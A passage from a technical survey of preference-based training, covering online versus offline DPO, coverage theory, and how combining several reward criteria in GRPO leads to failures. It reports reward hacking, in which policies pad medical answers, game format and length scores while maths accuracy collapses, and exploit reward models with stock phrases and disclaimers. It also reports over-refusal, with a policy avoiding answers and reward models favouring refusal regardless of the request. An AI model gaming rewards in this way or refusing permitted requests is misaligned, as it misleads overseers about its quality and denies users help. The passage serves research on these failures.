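New labels can correct the mistake. The policy now writes some detailed but inaccurate answers, and when people compare these with plain ones, they mostly choose the plain ones. Online DPO can correct the mistake in the same way if people label the new pairs. When a language model picks the winner, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, the labels add information about that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

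Fresh labels correct overrating more readily than underrating, because the policy often writes combinations the model overrates and soon gets feedback on them, but it may hardly ever write combinations the model underrates. Suppose the original comparisons left out answers that are both accurate and detailed. The additive guess for them is 2 − 1 = 1, while the true score is 3. With β = 0.2 and the same uniform reference model, the best policy for the guess writes such answers 0.7% of the time, while the best policy for the true reward writes them 99.3% of the time. Almost none of the new pairs would include the best kind of answer unless developers sampled more widely.

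A frozen reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the original answers. In one of Swamy and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o labelled answers written by the fine-tuned starting model. Training on those labels worked about as well as training on new answers from the same model, ranked by a reward model fitted to the labels. The frozen model's scores were therefore a good substitute for GPT-4o's labels on familiar kinds of answer. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a large preference model in place of human labellers and fitted a smaller one to its choices. But as training went on, the smaller model's choices matched the larger one's less and less often on the answers that the policy wrote.

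### How unlabelled answers can help

New answers can be useful without any labels, because they show how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, built a theory of the difference between DPO and RLHF on this point. They assume that the comparisons come from answers the reference model wrote, and they measure coverage by the largest value of

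```
π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)
```

over all prompts and answers. A large value means that the policy π often writes something the reference model rarely or never writes, so the comparisons contain little evidence about it.

Their counterexample has three possible answers, and the reference model writes only the first two. If a DPO policy's implicit rewards for those two answers are each 0.1 too low, the gap between them is still correct, so comparisons can't reveal the error. But with β = 1, the probabilities of the first two answers sum to e^(−0.1), or about 90%, and the third answer gets the remaining 10%. With β = 0.1, the third answer gets 63%. The KL divergence from the reference model is infinite in both cases, because the reference model never writes that answer.

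RLHF avoids this because it calculates the KL penalty on answers that the policy itself writes. If the policy started to write the third answer, the penalty would become enormous. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs a limit on the coverage ratio for every possible policy, which they call global coverage. RLHF needs one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. In both cases, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

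```
C × √ε
```

where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers and C is the relevant limit on the ratio. The limit for RLHF is never larger than the one for DPO and can be much smaller. The result for RLHF also requires the reward model's scores to stay within a fixed range, which developers can ensure by clipping them.

The counterexample shows that DPO can fail in this way, but not that it usually does. Language models also give almost every string of words some probability, so in practice the ratio is very large rather than infinite.

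When criteria interact, the KL penalty in RLHF gives limited protection. Suppose again that the comparisons include no answers that are detailed but fail the other criterion. The DPO loss is the same whether the policy writes such answers 0.1% or 50% of the time, as long as the other three kinds keep the same proportions relative to one another. In RLHF, the KL penalty keeps these answers rare if the reference model rarely writes them. If the reference model writes them often and the dataset happens to leave them out, the penalty does not correct a wrong reward score.

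Song and colleagues used the idea to design HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the original comparisons and adds a KL penalty on new, unlabelled answers. They trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries.

| Policy | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
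| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the summaries and kept the policy closer to its starting point without extra information about people's preferences. It still had a lower win rate than PPO in comparable experiments, so limiting drift seems to explain only part of the advantage of online training.

Coverage also depends on how a model generalises. Song and colleagues describe a case with three answers in which the features of the second lie halfway between those of the first and third. If people prefer the second answer to the third, DPO can correctly rank the first above both, even though no comparison includes it. Starting from equal probabilities of 33%, one such update raises the first answer to 67% and lowers the second to 24% and the third to 9%. The policy improves even though the answer people preferred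 in the comparison becomes less likely.

This works because the features contribute additively. In the accurate/detailed example, the additive model scores "detailed only" at +1 by the same kind of inference, but that score is wrong because accuracy and detail interact.

### Tests of why online training works better

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an early test of whether coverage explains the advantage of online training. They trained T5 models with 770 million parameters online and offline, using a loss similar to DPO's. The online version did better on all four datasets at the same KL divergence from the starting model. They then saved every labelled pair of answers that the online policy had generated, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training, so the offline policy had the same answers and labels in a different order.

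On three of the datasets, this brought little improvement. On the fourth, from the Chatbot Arena website, the shuffled data brought offline training much closer to the online result. Coverage alone therefore can't explain the gap in general. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers didn't have to come from the latest version of the policy. The quality of the answers wasn't enough either, since pairs written by the finished online policy were of little use for training the original model offline.

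The order might matter because a limited policy has to compromise between different kinds of pair. Online DPO gradually shifts its comparisons towards the kinds of answer the policy writes most often, and shuffling would mix the early pairs back in at the end. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments allow a closer comparison, because online and offline training used the same starting model, human comparisons, DPO loss and settings. For the online version, the policy generated 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to those human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became the new pair. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO with the same number of training steps. A round of online DPO after offline DPO also improved the policy further, and a second pass over the original data did not explain the gain.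 The result held when the team replaced GPT-4o's judgements with a direct calculation of how well each policy fitted the human comparisons, including the KL penalty.

A training pair made from the best and worst of 25 summaries is likely to have a larger quality gap than a human-labelled pair. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of this larger gap from the effect of using new answers.

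Since the new labels contained no extra human information, the team looked for other explanations. One was that online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They accept that this contributes, but HyPO adds the same protection and doesn't close the gap. Some methods with no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model also do well.

A second explanation was that extra samples make the optimisation easier even if they are redundant, much as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku puzzle easier without changing its solution. To test this, the team added prompts from another dataset and nearly tripled the number of new pairs, but the win rate barely changed. So more redundant data doesn't always help, although the first batch may still have helped.

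Reward models may gain more than policies do from comparisons between many different models' answers. But when all the training answers came from the fine-tuned model, a round of online DPO still improved the offline policy. Online DPO that started from the fine-tuned model only matched offline DPO, so the gain in this narrower setting came from ranking the answers of an already improved policy.

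Another possible explanation was that reward models predict better on unfamiliar answers, and whole-answer reward models did. Swamy and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why the same starting model and data should produce a better reward model than policy. They favour the generation–verification gap described earlier. If they are right, sampling helps by turning what the reward model has learned into a better policy, but it would not supply an interaction between criteria that the comparisons never revealed.

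### How fresh the answers need to be

Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much of the online advantage remains when a slightly outdated copy of the policy writes the answers. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they varied how often they refreshed that copy. A program checked the final answers to maths problems, and a frozen reward model scored the answers to chat prompts. The table gives accuracy on two maths tests and GPT-4o's scores on two chat benchmarks.

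| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
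| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On the maths tests, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On chat prompts, a gap of 100 updates made training too unstable, but gaps of 5 and 10 gave most of the benefit. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, although only GRPO used the size of the reward model's scores. These results fit Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling does no harm, and suggest that offline DPO's disadvantage here came mainly from its old answers rather than its loss.

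But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of new answers from the effect of new labels. The maths checker has the correct result, so it gives each new answer a reliable new label. On chat prompts, the same reward model labelled the pairs for offline and online DPO, but it labelled many more answers for the online policy. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the reward model learned from the same human comparisons as the offline policy.

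Sampling new answers also didn't preserve skills outside the training task. Online DPO on chat prompts alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 32.0 to 62.8 but lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on both chat and maths prompts, using the maths checker for the maths problems, the model reached 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on Math500.

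## What goes wrong when reinforcement learning optimises several criteria at once?

When developers score each new answer separately on several criteria during online training, they usually combine the scores in a weighted sum, which cannot represent interactions between the criteria. The policy then tends to improve on the easiest criteria, sometimes while the most important one gets worse. Nonlinear combinations can prevent some of this, but when the rewards are learned from comparisons, these combinations require information that the comparisons don't contain.

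The scores can come from a learned reward model, a language model that judges answers against a rubric, or a rule checker, which is a program that tests something exact, such as whether a final answer matches the known one. Most of the experiments below used rubric judges or rule checkers, so their results may not carry over to learned reward models.

### From separate scores to one update

Suppose people's preferences follow the accurate/detailed reward, r = 2a − d + 2ad, but a developer scores accuracy and detail separately and adds the scores with weights of 3 and 1. The table shows the advantages when GRPO draws one answer of each kind.

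| Answer | True reward | Advantage | Weighted sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Detailed only | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Accurate only | 2 | +1 | 3 | +1 |
| Both | 3 | +2 | 4 | +2 |

The weighted sum gives the accurate answers the right advantages but swaps those of the two inaccurate answers, so training favours detailed inaccurate answers over plain inaccurate ones.

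The error matters more on hard prompts, because developers often also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the group above, this leaves a gap of 0.63 between the two inaccurate answers. If the model can't answer a prompt accurately and half of its answers are detailed, the rewards are 0 and 1, and the gap after division is 2. Detail therefore has about three times as much effect on such prompts, where it only does harm.

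### When easy criteria make up for an essential one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests weighted sums on medical questions. The team trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, using a rubric judge to check each answer, and measured coverage and appropriateness on the health benchmark HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, the kind of score that training rewarded. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the team kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model not used in training judged both.

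After training with a weighted sum, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

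The team then kept the optimiser and the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. In one version, they sorted the criteria into all-or-nothing groups, and in another, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. They also tested their own method, ProRubric, which rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as "delaying urgent care", that cancels the group's credit.

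| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
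| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

All-or-nothing groups, which give reward only when an answer meets every criterion in the group, change how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose a policy makes the right referral in 20% of its answers and independently reminds the patient to drink water in 50%. Under a weighted sum with a weight of one half on each criterion, always giving the reminder adds 0.25 to the average reward. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it adds only 0.10, because most answers still lack the referral. Once every answer has the reminder, raising the referral rate from 20% to 70% adds 0.50 under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.25 under the sum.

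The results are evidence against scoring items separately and adding up the scores, but not for strict conjunctions in particular, since partial credit and a single overall score did about as well. All-or-nothing rewards can also leave the policy with little to learn from, because GRPO makes no update from the rewards when every answer in a group gets the same reward. With a single ProRubric group, this happened in about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers.

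Every alternative still left appropriateness far below the untrained model's 54.1. The team attributes ProRubric's result to its adding the groups' scores together, which means extra material can still raise the total. This can't be the whole explanation, because the single-group version and the overall score don't add group scores and did no better.

An experiment on the untrained model's answers suggests another cause. The team edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the rewards changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Scoring the criteria in all-or-nothing groups removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points. Perhaps many of the groups had already failed, so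 a further omission did not change their scores.

Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered there too.

Rubrics may also fail because they leave out important faults. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version or the reference model and write new criteria for differences that the rubric missed. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. In their theoretical argument, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks, and they bound the error in the policy's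 update by the total weight of the missing criteria. A complete list of criteria would then remove the error, but when accuracy and detail interact, the list also needs an item for their combination.

### When the total rises and accuracy falls

Training on a weighted sum of rewards can lower accuracy even when the sum is highest for the right answers. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO. The reward was an equally weighted sum of rule-based scores for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. By the end of training, average accuracy on three maths tests had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5%, while the format score had risen from 25.6 to 94.4.

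The answer with the highest summed reward is still correct, well formatted and within the length limit. But the policy can learn format and length much faster than mathematics. A correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format get the same total if they score equally on length, so GRPO treats them alike. Once most answers are short, well formatted and wrong, few groups contain a correct answer for the policy to learn from.

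Giving accuracy twice the weight of each other criterion raised final accuracy to 45.9%, still below the model's starting accuracy. AMRP, a method from Yuan and colleagues, adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to criteria with low, unstable or stagnant scores. It reached 60.7% accuracy, though the format score dropped to 70.2. AMRP still uses a weighted sum at each step, so it changes the balance between criteria but doesn't represent interactions between them.

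The drop in accuracy also depended on the algorithm. With equal fixed weights, PPO finished at 54.3% accuracy, close to the untrained model, so the large drop under GRPO does not apply to online reinforcement learning in general.

Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions with citations, using automatic evaluators for correctness and citation quality. With the two criteria weighted equally, Llama 3.1 8B's citation score on the ELI5 dataset rose from 38.9 to 71.7, but its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. Both scores improved on the ASQA dataset.

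The problem was much smaller with learned rewards. For open-ended prompts, the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tended to rise and fall together. Weighting them equally raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 57.9 to 78.9, and AMRP reached only 79.5. But ArmoRM also supplied the test scores, so the test could not show whether the policy had exploited ArmoRM's errors.

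Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that training against one learned reward model may not improve the score from another trained on the same data. Combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not end it, because all the models sometimes made similar errors, which no way of combining their scores can correct.

### When training on one criterion harms another

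Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a simple rule for which criteria a small training step will improve. The step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηs), where s is the combined score and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Answers with above-average scores become more likely, so the average score on a criterion m changes by

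```
η × covariance( score on m, combined score )
```

to a first approximation. The covariance is over the answers that the current policy writes to a prompt. A criterion improves if answers that do well on it also tend to have high combined scores, and gets worse if they tend to have low ones.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are long and 60% of those are correct, while only 20% of its short answers are correct. If correctness and brevity each earn one point, the covariance between correctness and the total is 0.14, so accuracy rises. If brevity earns three points instead, the covariance is −0.06 and accuracy falls. This conflict arises because the policy's short answers are more often wrong, and it can occur even if people's preferences are perfectly additive.

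The same rule shows how averages can hide an interaction. If a policy writes the four kinds of answer equally often, the covariance between detail and the accurate/detailed reward is zero. A small step therefore barely changes how often the policy gives detail overall, but it makes detail more common in accurate answers and less common in inaccurate ones.

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing ways and one new way of combining objectives on maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They counted a run as showing interference if one score fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the score that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the fixed weighted sum caused interference. The pattern was similar with GRPO, where 21 of 30 runs showed interference.

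To check whether unstable training explained the low accuracy, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when a fixed weighted sum combined all three objectives. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from training on the objectives together. Similar trade-offs appeared on other tasks. On a programming benchmark, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as their average length dropped from 73 tokens to 19.

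The covariance rule doesn't explain all of these losses. On the maths problems, accuracy had a negative covariance with the combined score on almost no prompts, yet accuracy still fell from a peak of 50% to 36% with the fixed sum. The rule describes one small step, and its errors can add up over a long run. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a criterion's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tested, COVER increased final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, by which point accuracy had 74% of the total weight. On a summarisation task, the summaries still shrank under COVER until they covered almost none of the content.

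### Criteria that a combined reward suppresses

Adding up scores can also cause GRPO to discourage something that every scorer counted as good. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example with four answers and four criteria worth 3, 3, 1 and 1 points.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | 6 | +1.61 |
| 2 | First and third | 4 | −0.23 |
| 3 | Second and third | 4 | −0.23 |
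| 4 | First | 3 | −1.15 |

Only answers 2 and 3 meet the third criterion, and both have negative advantages. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every word in it, so the update makes the passages that meet this criterion less likely. No answer meets the fourth criterion, so the policy can't learn to meet it from this group.

When Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, more than 25% of the samples had at least one suppressed criterion throughout training. To find the words that met such a criterion, CriPO prompts the same model to revise the answer so that it no longer meets the criterion. Words in the original answer that become very unlikely under this prompt probably expressed the criterion. CriPO removes the penalty on those words, or gives them a small positive advantage if no answer with a positive advantage met the criterion.

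CriPO also has a separate method for teaching criteria that no answer met. Together, the two methods raised Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks to 72.4, compared with 69.1 for GRPO. The correction for suppressed criteria modestly reduced the share of medical test samples with a suppressed criterion, from 25.1% to 22.7%. The benchmark scores were weighted sums, so they don't measure whether the policy learned an interaction.

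Some suppression is correct when criteria interact. Under the true reward for accuracy and detail, a detailed answer has an advantage of −2 if it is inaccurate and +2 if it is accurate. These advantages sum to zero, and half of the answers are detailed, so Xia and colleagues' definition would count detail as suppressed. Their correction would remove the penalty for detail in the inaccurate answer, where the policy should learn to leave it out. Before protecting a criterion, a developer needs to know whether it is valuable on its own or only in combination with others.

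### Nonlinear rewards

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tried to stop high scores on one criterion from hiding very low scores on another. They borrowed the Inada conditions from economics, under which a person gains a great deal from the first units of a good and less and less from each further one. Their transformation sets a threshold τ for an acceptable score and changes a score R to

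```
( (R − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1 ) / (1 − γ)     if R is above τ
k × (R − τ)                             if R is at or below τ
```

A larger k increases the penalty for low scores, and a larger γ reduces the benefit of raising a score that is already acceptable. When γ = 1, the first line becomes log(R − τ + 1).

The team chose τ = 0, γ = 1 and k = 2 by searching over a small set of values. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added it to the unchanged helpfulness score. Suppose one answer scores −2 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.5 for both. Without the transformation, both answers total 1. With it, the first totals −1 and the second about 0.91.

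Tests of the method used Gemma 2B, with learned reward models for both scores and a larger Gemma model as the judge. Excluding ties, the judge found the new policy's answers more harmless than those of a policy trained on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons, and more helpful in 52%. Over half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. Training on the plain sum had led that policy to exploit the reward models by adding smiley faces, stock phrases and irrelevant medical disclaimers.

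The new policy's results depended heavily on the settings. With k = 1, which removes the extra penalty for low scores, it won only 7% of the untied helpfulness comparisons because it often avoided answering. With γ = 0, which removes the diminishing returns, it won 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness.

The Inada transformation applies a nonlinear function to each score separately and then adds the results. The criteria therefore don't interact, so the transformation couldn't express the accurate/detailed reward.

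*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a transformation that comes closer to a logical "and". For each criterion, it subtracts a reference value for the prompt and takes the logarithm of the logistic function:

```
log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )
```

One can read σ( r − r_ref ) as the probability that the answer is good on that criterion. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying them, so the total represents the probability that the answer is good on every criterion, assuming independence. With reference values of zero, the harmful answer in the example has an 11% chance of being good on both criteria, and the other answer has a 39% chance. This reward is again a sum of separate terms, whereas a reward equal to the product of the probabilities, or to the lowest score, would make the criteria interact.

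### The constant that comparisons leave open

When scores come from comparisons, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the choices that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so the comparisons can't determine that constant. This doesn't affect a weighted sum, because the constant changes every answer's total equally and drops out of the advantages. With most nonlinear rules, the constant can change the advantages, so these rules need scores with a fixed zero point.

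Suppose separate reward models score two answers for accuracy and clarity, and each answer's combined reward is the lower of its two scores. Adding 3 to every clarity score can change which answer gets the higher reward.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | (2, 0), lowest 0 | (1, 1), lowest 1 | Answer 2 |
| 3 added to clarity | (2, 3), lowest 2 | (1, 4), lowest 1 | Answer 1 |

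Both versions of the clarity scores predict exactly the same choices, so more comparisons of the same kind can't settle which answer should win.

The Inada transformation has the same weakness. If we add 3 to both harmlessness scores in the earlier example, the harmful answer's score rises from −2 to 1, which is above the threshold. That answer then wins, with a total of 3.69 against 2.00. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used one threshold for all prompts and acknowledge that choosing it well is an open problem. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a threshold that works on average may still be wrong for many prompts.

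DPO's implicit rewards also have this problem. The constant is fixed because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, but its value depends on the reference model. Suppose a DPO policy has learned from comparisons of accuracy alone that an accurate answer is worth 2 points more than an inaccurate one, with β = 1. If the reference model is accurate 50% of the time on one prompt and 90% of the time on another, the implicit reward of an accurate answer is 0.57 on the first and 0.09 on the second. A rule that required at least 0.3 would accept the accurate answer to the first prompt and reject the one to the second, even though people's preferences were the same for both.

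One remedy is to subtract the scores of a reference answer to the same prompt from each answer's scores. If the reference answer scores (0, 0) in the table's original units, it scores (0, 3) after the shift. Subtraction then gives (2, 0) for answer 1 and (1, 1) for answer 2 both before and after the shift, so answer 2 wins both times. But the choice of reference answer matters, because one that originally scored (0, −3) would make answer 1 win both times. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Reward Model Aggregation*, also stress that proper reference values are important when combining reward models with logical operations.

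Developers could instead ask people whether an answer is good enough on each criterion. Rubric judges and rule checkers already assess answers this way, which is why the all-or-nothing groups in the medical study needed no reference value. Their pass marks can still be wrong, but they don't depend on which answers are being compared.

Rules such as taking the lowest score also need the criteria to be scored in comparable units. The Bradley–Terry model determines the size of the gap between two responses' scores from how consistently people choose one over the other. If people agree more about clarity than about accuracy, the gaps in clarity scores will be larger even if clarity matters less to them.

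### One reward model for two goals

Developers can avoid combining scores by training a single reward model on comparisons about different goals. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested this on HH-RLHF, which has separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on either set or both. Models trained on both often did worse than those trained on one.

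Retention, the main measure, is the share of cases the mixed model got right among those that at least one single-goal model got right. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. These averages may overstate the loss. The single-goal models often make opposite mistakes, so on many tests they get almost every case right between them, although neither could alone. On those tests, retention is close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy.

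Accuracy on individual tests gives a clearer picture.

| Correct behaviour | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse unsafe requests (XSTest) | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Answer safe requests that look unsafe (XSTest) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Refuse dangerous requests (RewardBench) | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |

On XSTest, the harmlessness models favoured refusal almost regardless of the request, and the helpfulness models favoured answering. Only the mixed models usually judged both safe and unsafe requests correctly. They had learned, at least in part, that the value of a refusal depends on what the user asks. This interaction is with the prompt rather than between two qualities of an answer, but it shows that a single learned reward can do more than average two goals. The mixed models did much worse on RewardBench's dangerous requests, where the harmlessness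 models were nearly perfect.

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for a cause inside the models by finding the neurons most active for each goal. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets spread across the layers in the same way. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to either goal lowered it by about one point at most.

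They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-goal model into the mixed model. A score of +1 meant that both copies changed accuracy on a test in the same direction, and −1 meant that they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50, against 0.38 for random neurons, so the two goals seem to use the same neurons in conflicting ways. On helpfulness tests, the average was −0.04, against 0.09 for random neurons, which is little evidence of a conflict.

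The mixed models also gave scores closer to zero, even when they ranked the answers correctly. With the same KL penalty, smaller gaps between scores would change a policy less. Tanwar and Atanasova did not train any policies, so they did not test how much the smaller gaps or the lower accuracy would affect a language model's answers.

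## Can pairwise methods be changed to handle interacting criteria?

Ordinary DPO can learn an interaction between criteria when people compare whole answers, the comparisons cover the right combinations and the policy is flexible enough. To make DPO handle several criteria better, researchers have changed the training pairs, the loss, the model's output layer, the source of the answers and the way they combine finished policies. Nearly all these changes help developers choose a trade-off, but few help with interactions because most of the methods still add up separate scores.

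### Pairs built around one criterion

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPS, a method for separating qualities that change together in training pairs. CAPS starts from a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes prompts for which the criterion may matter, and a pool of models writes 20 answers to each prompt. A judge model then gives every answer two scores from 1 to 10, one for how well it meets the criterion and one for overall quality. The instructions for the overall score leave the criterion out.

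CAPS drops a prompt unless the answers that meet the criterion beat the others on overall quality by 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. For the remaining prompts, it pairs an answer that meets the criterion with one that doesn't and calculates

```
attribution ratio = criterion gap / larger of (criterion gap, quality gap)
```

If the criterion scores differ by 4 and the quality scores by 2, the ratio is 1. If the differences are 2 and 5, the ratio is 0.4, which suggests that something other than the criterion explains much of the difference. CAPS drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6 and trains on the best remaining pairs with standard DPO.

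The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on a test of instruction-following (IFBench), a chat benchmark and a creative-writing benchmark.

| Training data | Pairs | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.7 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Human comparisons (HelpSteer3) | 35,000 | 32.3 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
| CAPS | 20,000 | 35.0 | 68.6 | 74.5 |

CAPS also raised the same model's score on PLawBench, a legal benchmark, from 41.3 to 47.9, using about 6,000 pairs built from Chinese statutes. Training on random pairs from the same pool of answers lowered the score to 33.4, so the selection of pairs mattered. Each result comes from a single training run.

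However, the filters can remove evidence of interactions. Take the accurate/detailed reward, r = 2a − d + 2ad, let the criterion be detail, and suppose that the quality scores follow the true reward. If half of the answers to a prompt are accurate, detail makes no difference on average, and CAPS drops the prompt. If 90% are accurate, detailed answers score 0.8 points higher on average, or about 0.84 standard deviations, and the prompt passes. But CAPS also requires the answer that meets the criterion to have the higher overall quality. It can therefore keep pairs in which detail improves an accurate answer, but it must drop every pair in which detail makes an inaccurate answer worse, so the remaining pairs train the policy to prefer detail without showing when detail lowers quality.

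CAPS handles dependence on the prompt better, since it can keep a criterion for some prompts and drop it for others. Wang and colleagues also built pairs around several legal provisions that apply together. These pairs raised the PLawBench score slightly, from 47.9 to 48.3, but there were 16,001 of them and only 6,158 single-provision pairs, so the gain may have come from the extra data. CAPS does not resolve conflicts between criteria.

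### One quality at a time, at several levels

Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to self-driving cars in *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment*. Their model proposed 128 trajectories for each traffic scene, and the five with the best overall scores became the winners. For each of four measures (avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, making progress and keeping a safe time to collision), they picked a loser that failed on that measure and, where possible, did well on others.

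The separation was incomplete because failures tend to occur together. The loser for collisions also failed on progress and time to collision, and the loser for leaving the drivable area also failed on progress. Zhao and colleagues still report that these targeted pairs worked better than DPO with a single overall objective. Their finished planner scored 89.8 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, compared with 89.6 for the best earlier planner of the same type.

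Even perfectly separated pairs would not reveal an interaction if every winner were good on every criterion. In the accurate/detailed example, removing detail from an answer with both qualities lowers its score by 1 point, and removing accuracy lowers it by 4. A model that adds up these losses scores an answer with neither quality at 3 − 1 − 4 = −2, when the true score is 0. It predicts that adding detail to an inaccurate answer raises the score by 1 point, when it actually lowers the score by 1.

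The missing evidence is a comparison between two inaccurate answers that differ only in detail. In the driving study, the equivalent would be to compare a fast and a slow trajectory that both leave the drivable area. Changing one quality at a time is therefore a good way to measure an interaction only if the other quality is present in some pairs and absent in others.

### MODPO and the other criteria as a margin

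Some methods keep the same pairs but change the loss. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which extends DPO to any weighted sum of criteria.

Suppose that developers have separate comparisons for helpfulness, with reward r₁, and harmlessness, with reward r₂. They first train an ordinary reward model for harmlessness. They then choose weights w₁ and w₂. By the closed form behind DPO, the best policy π for the weighted sum satisfies

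```
w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)
```

Solving for helpfulness gives

```
r₁(x, y) = [ β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − w₂ r₂(x, y) + β log Z(x) ] / w₁
```

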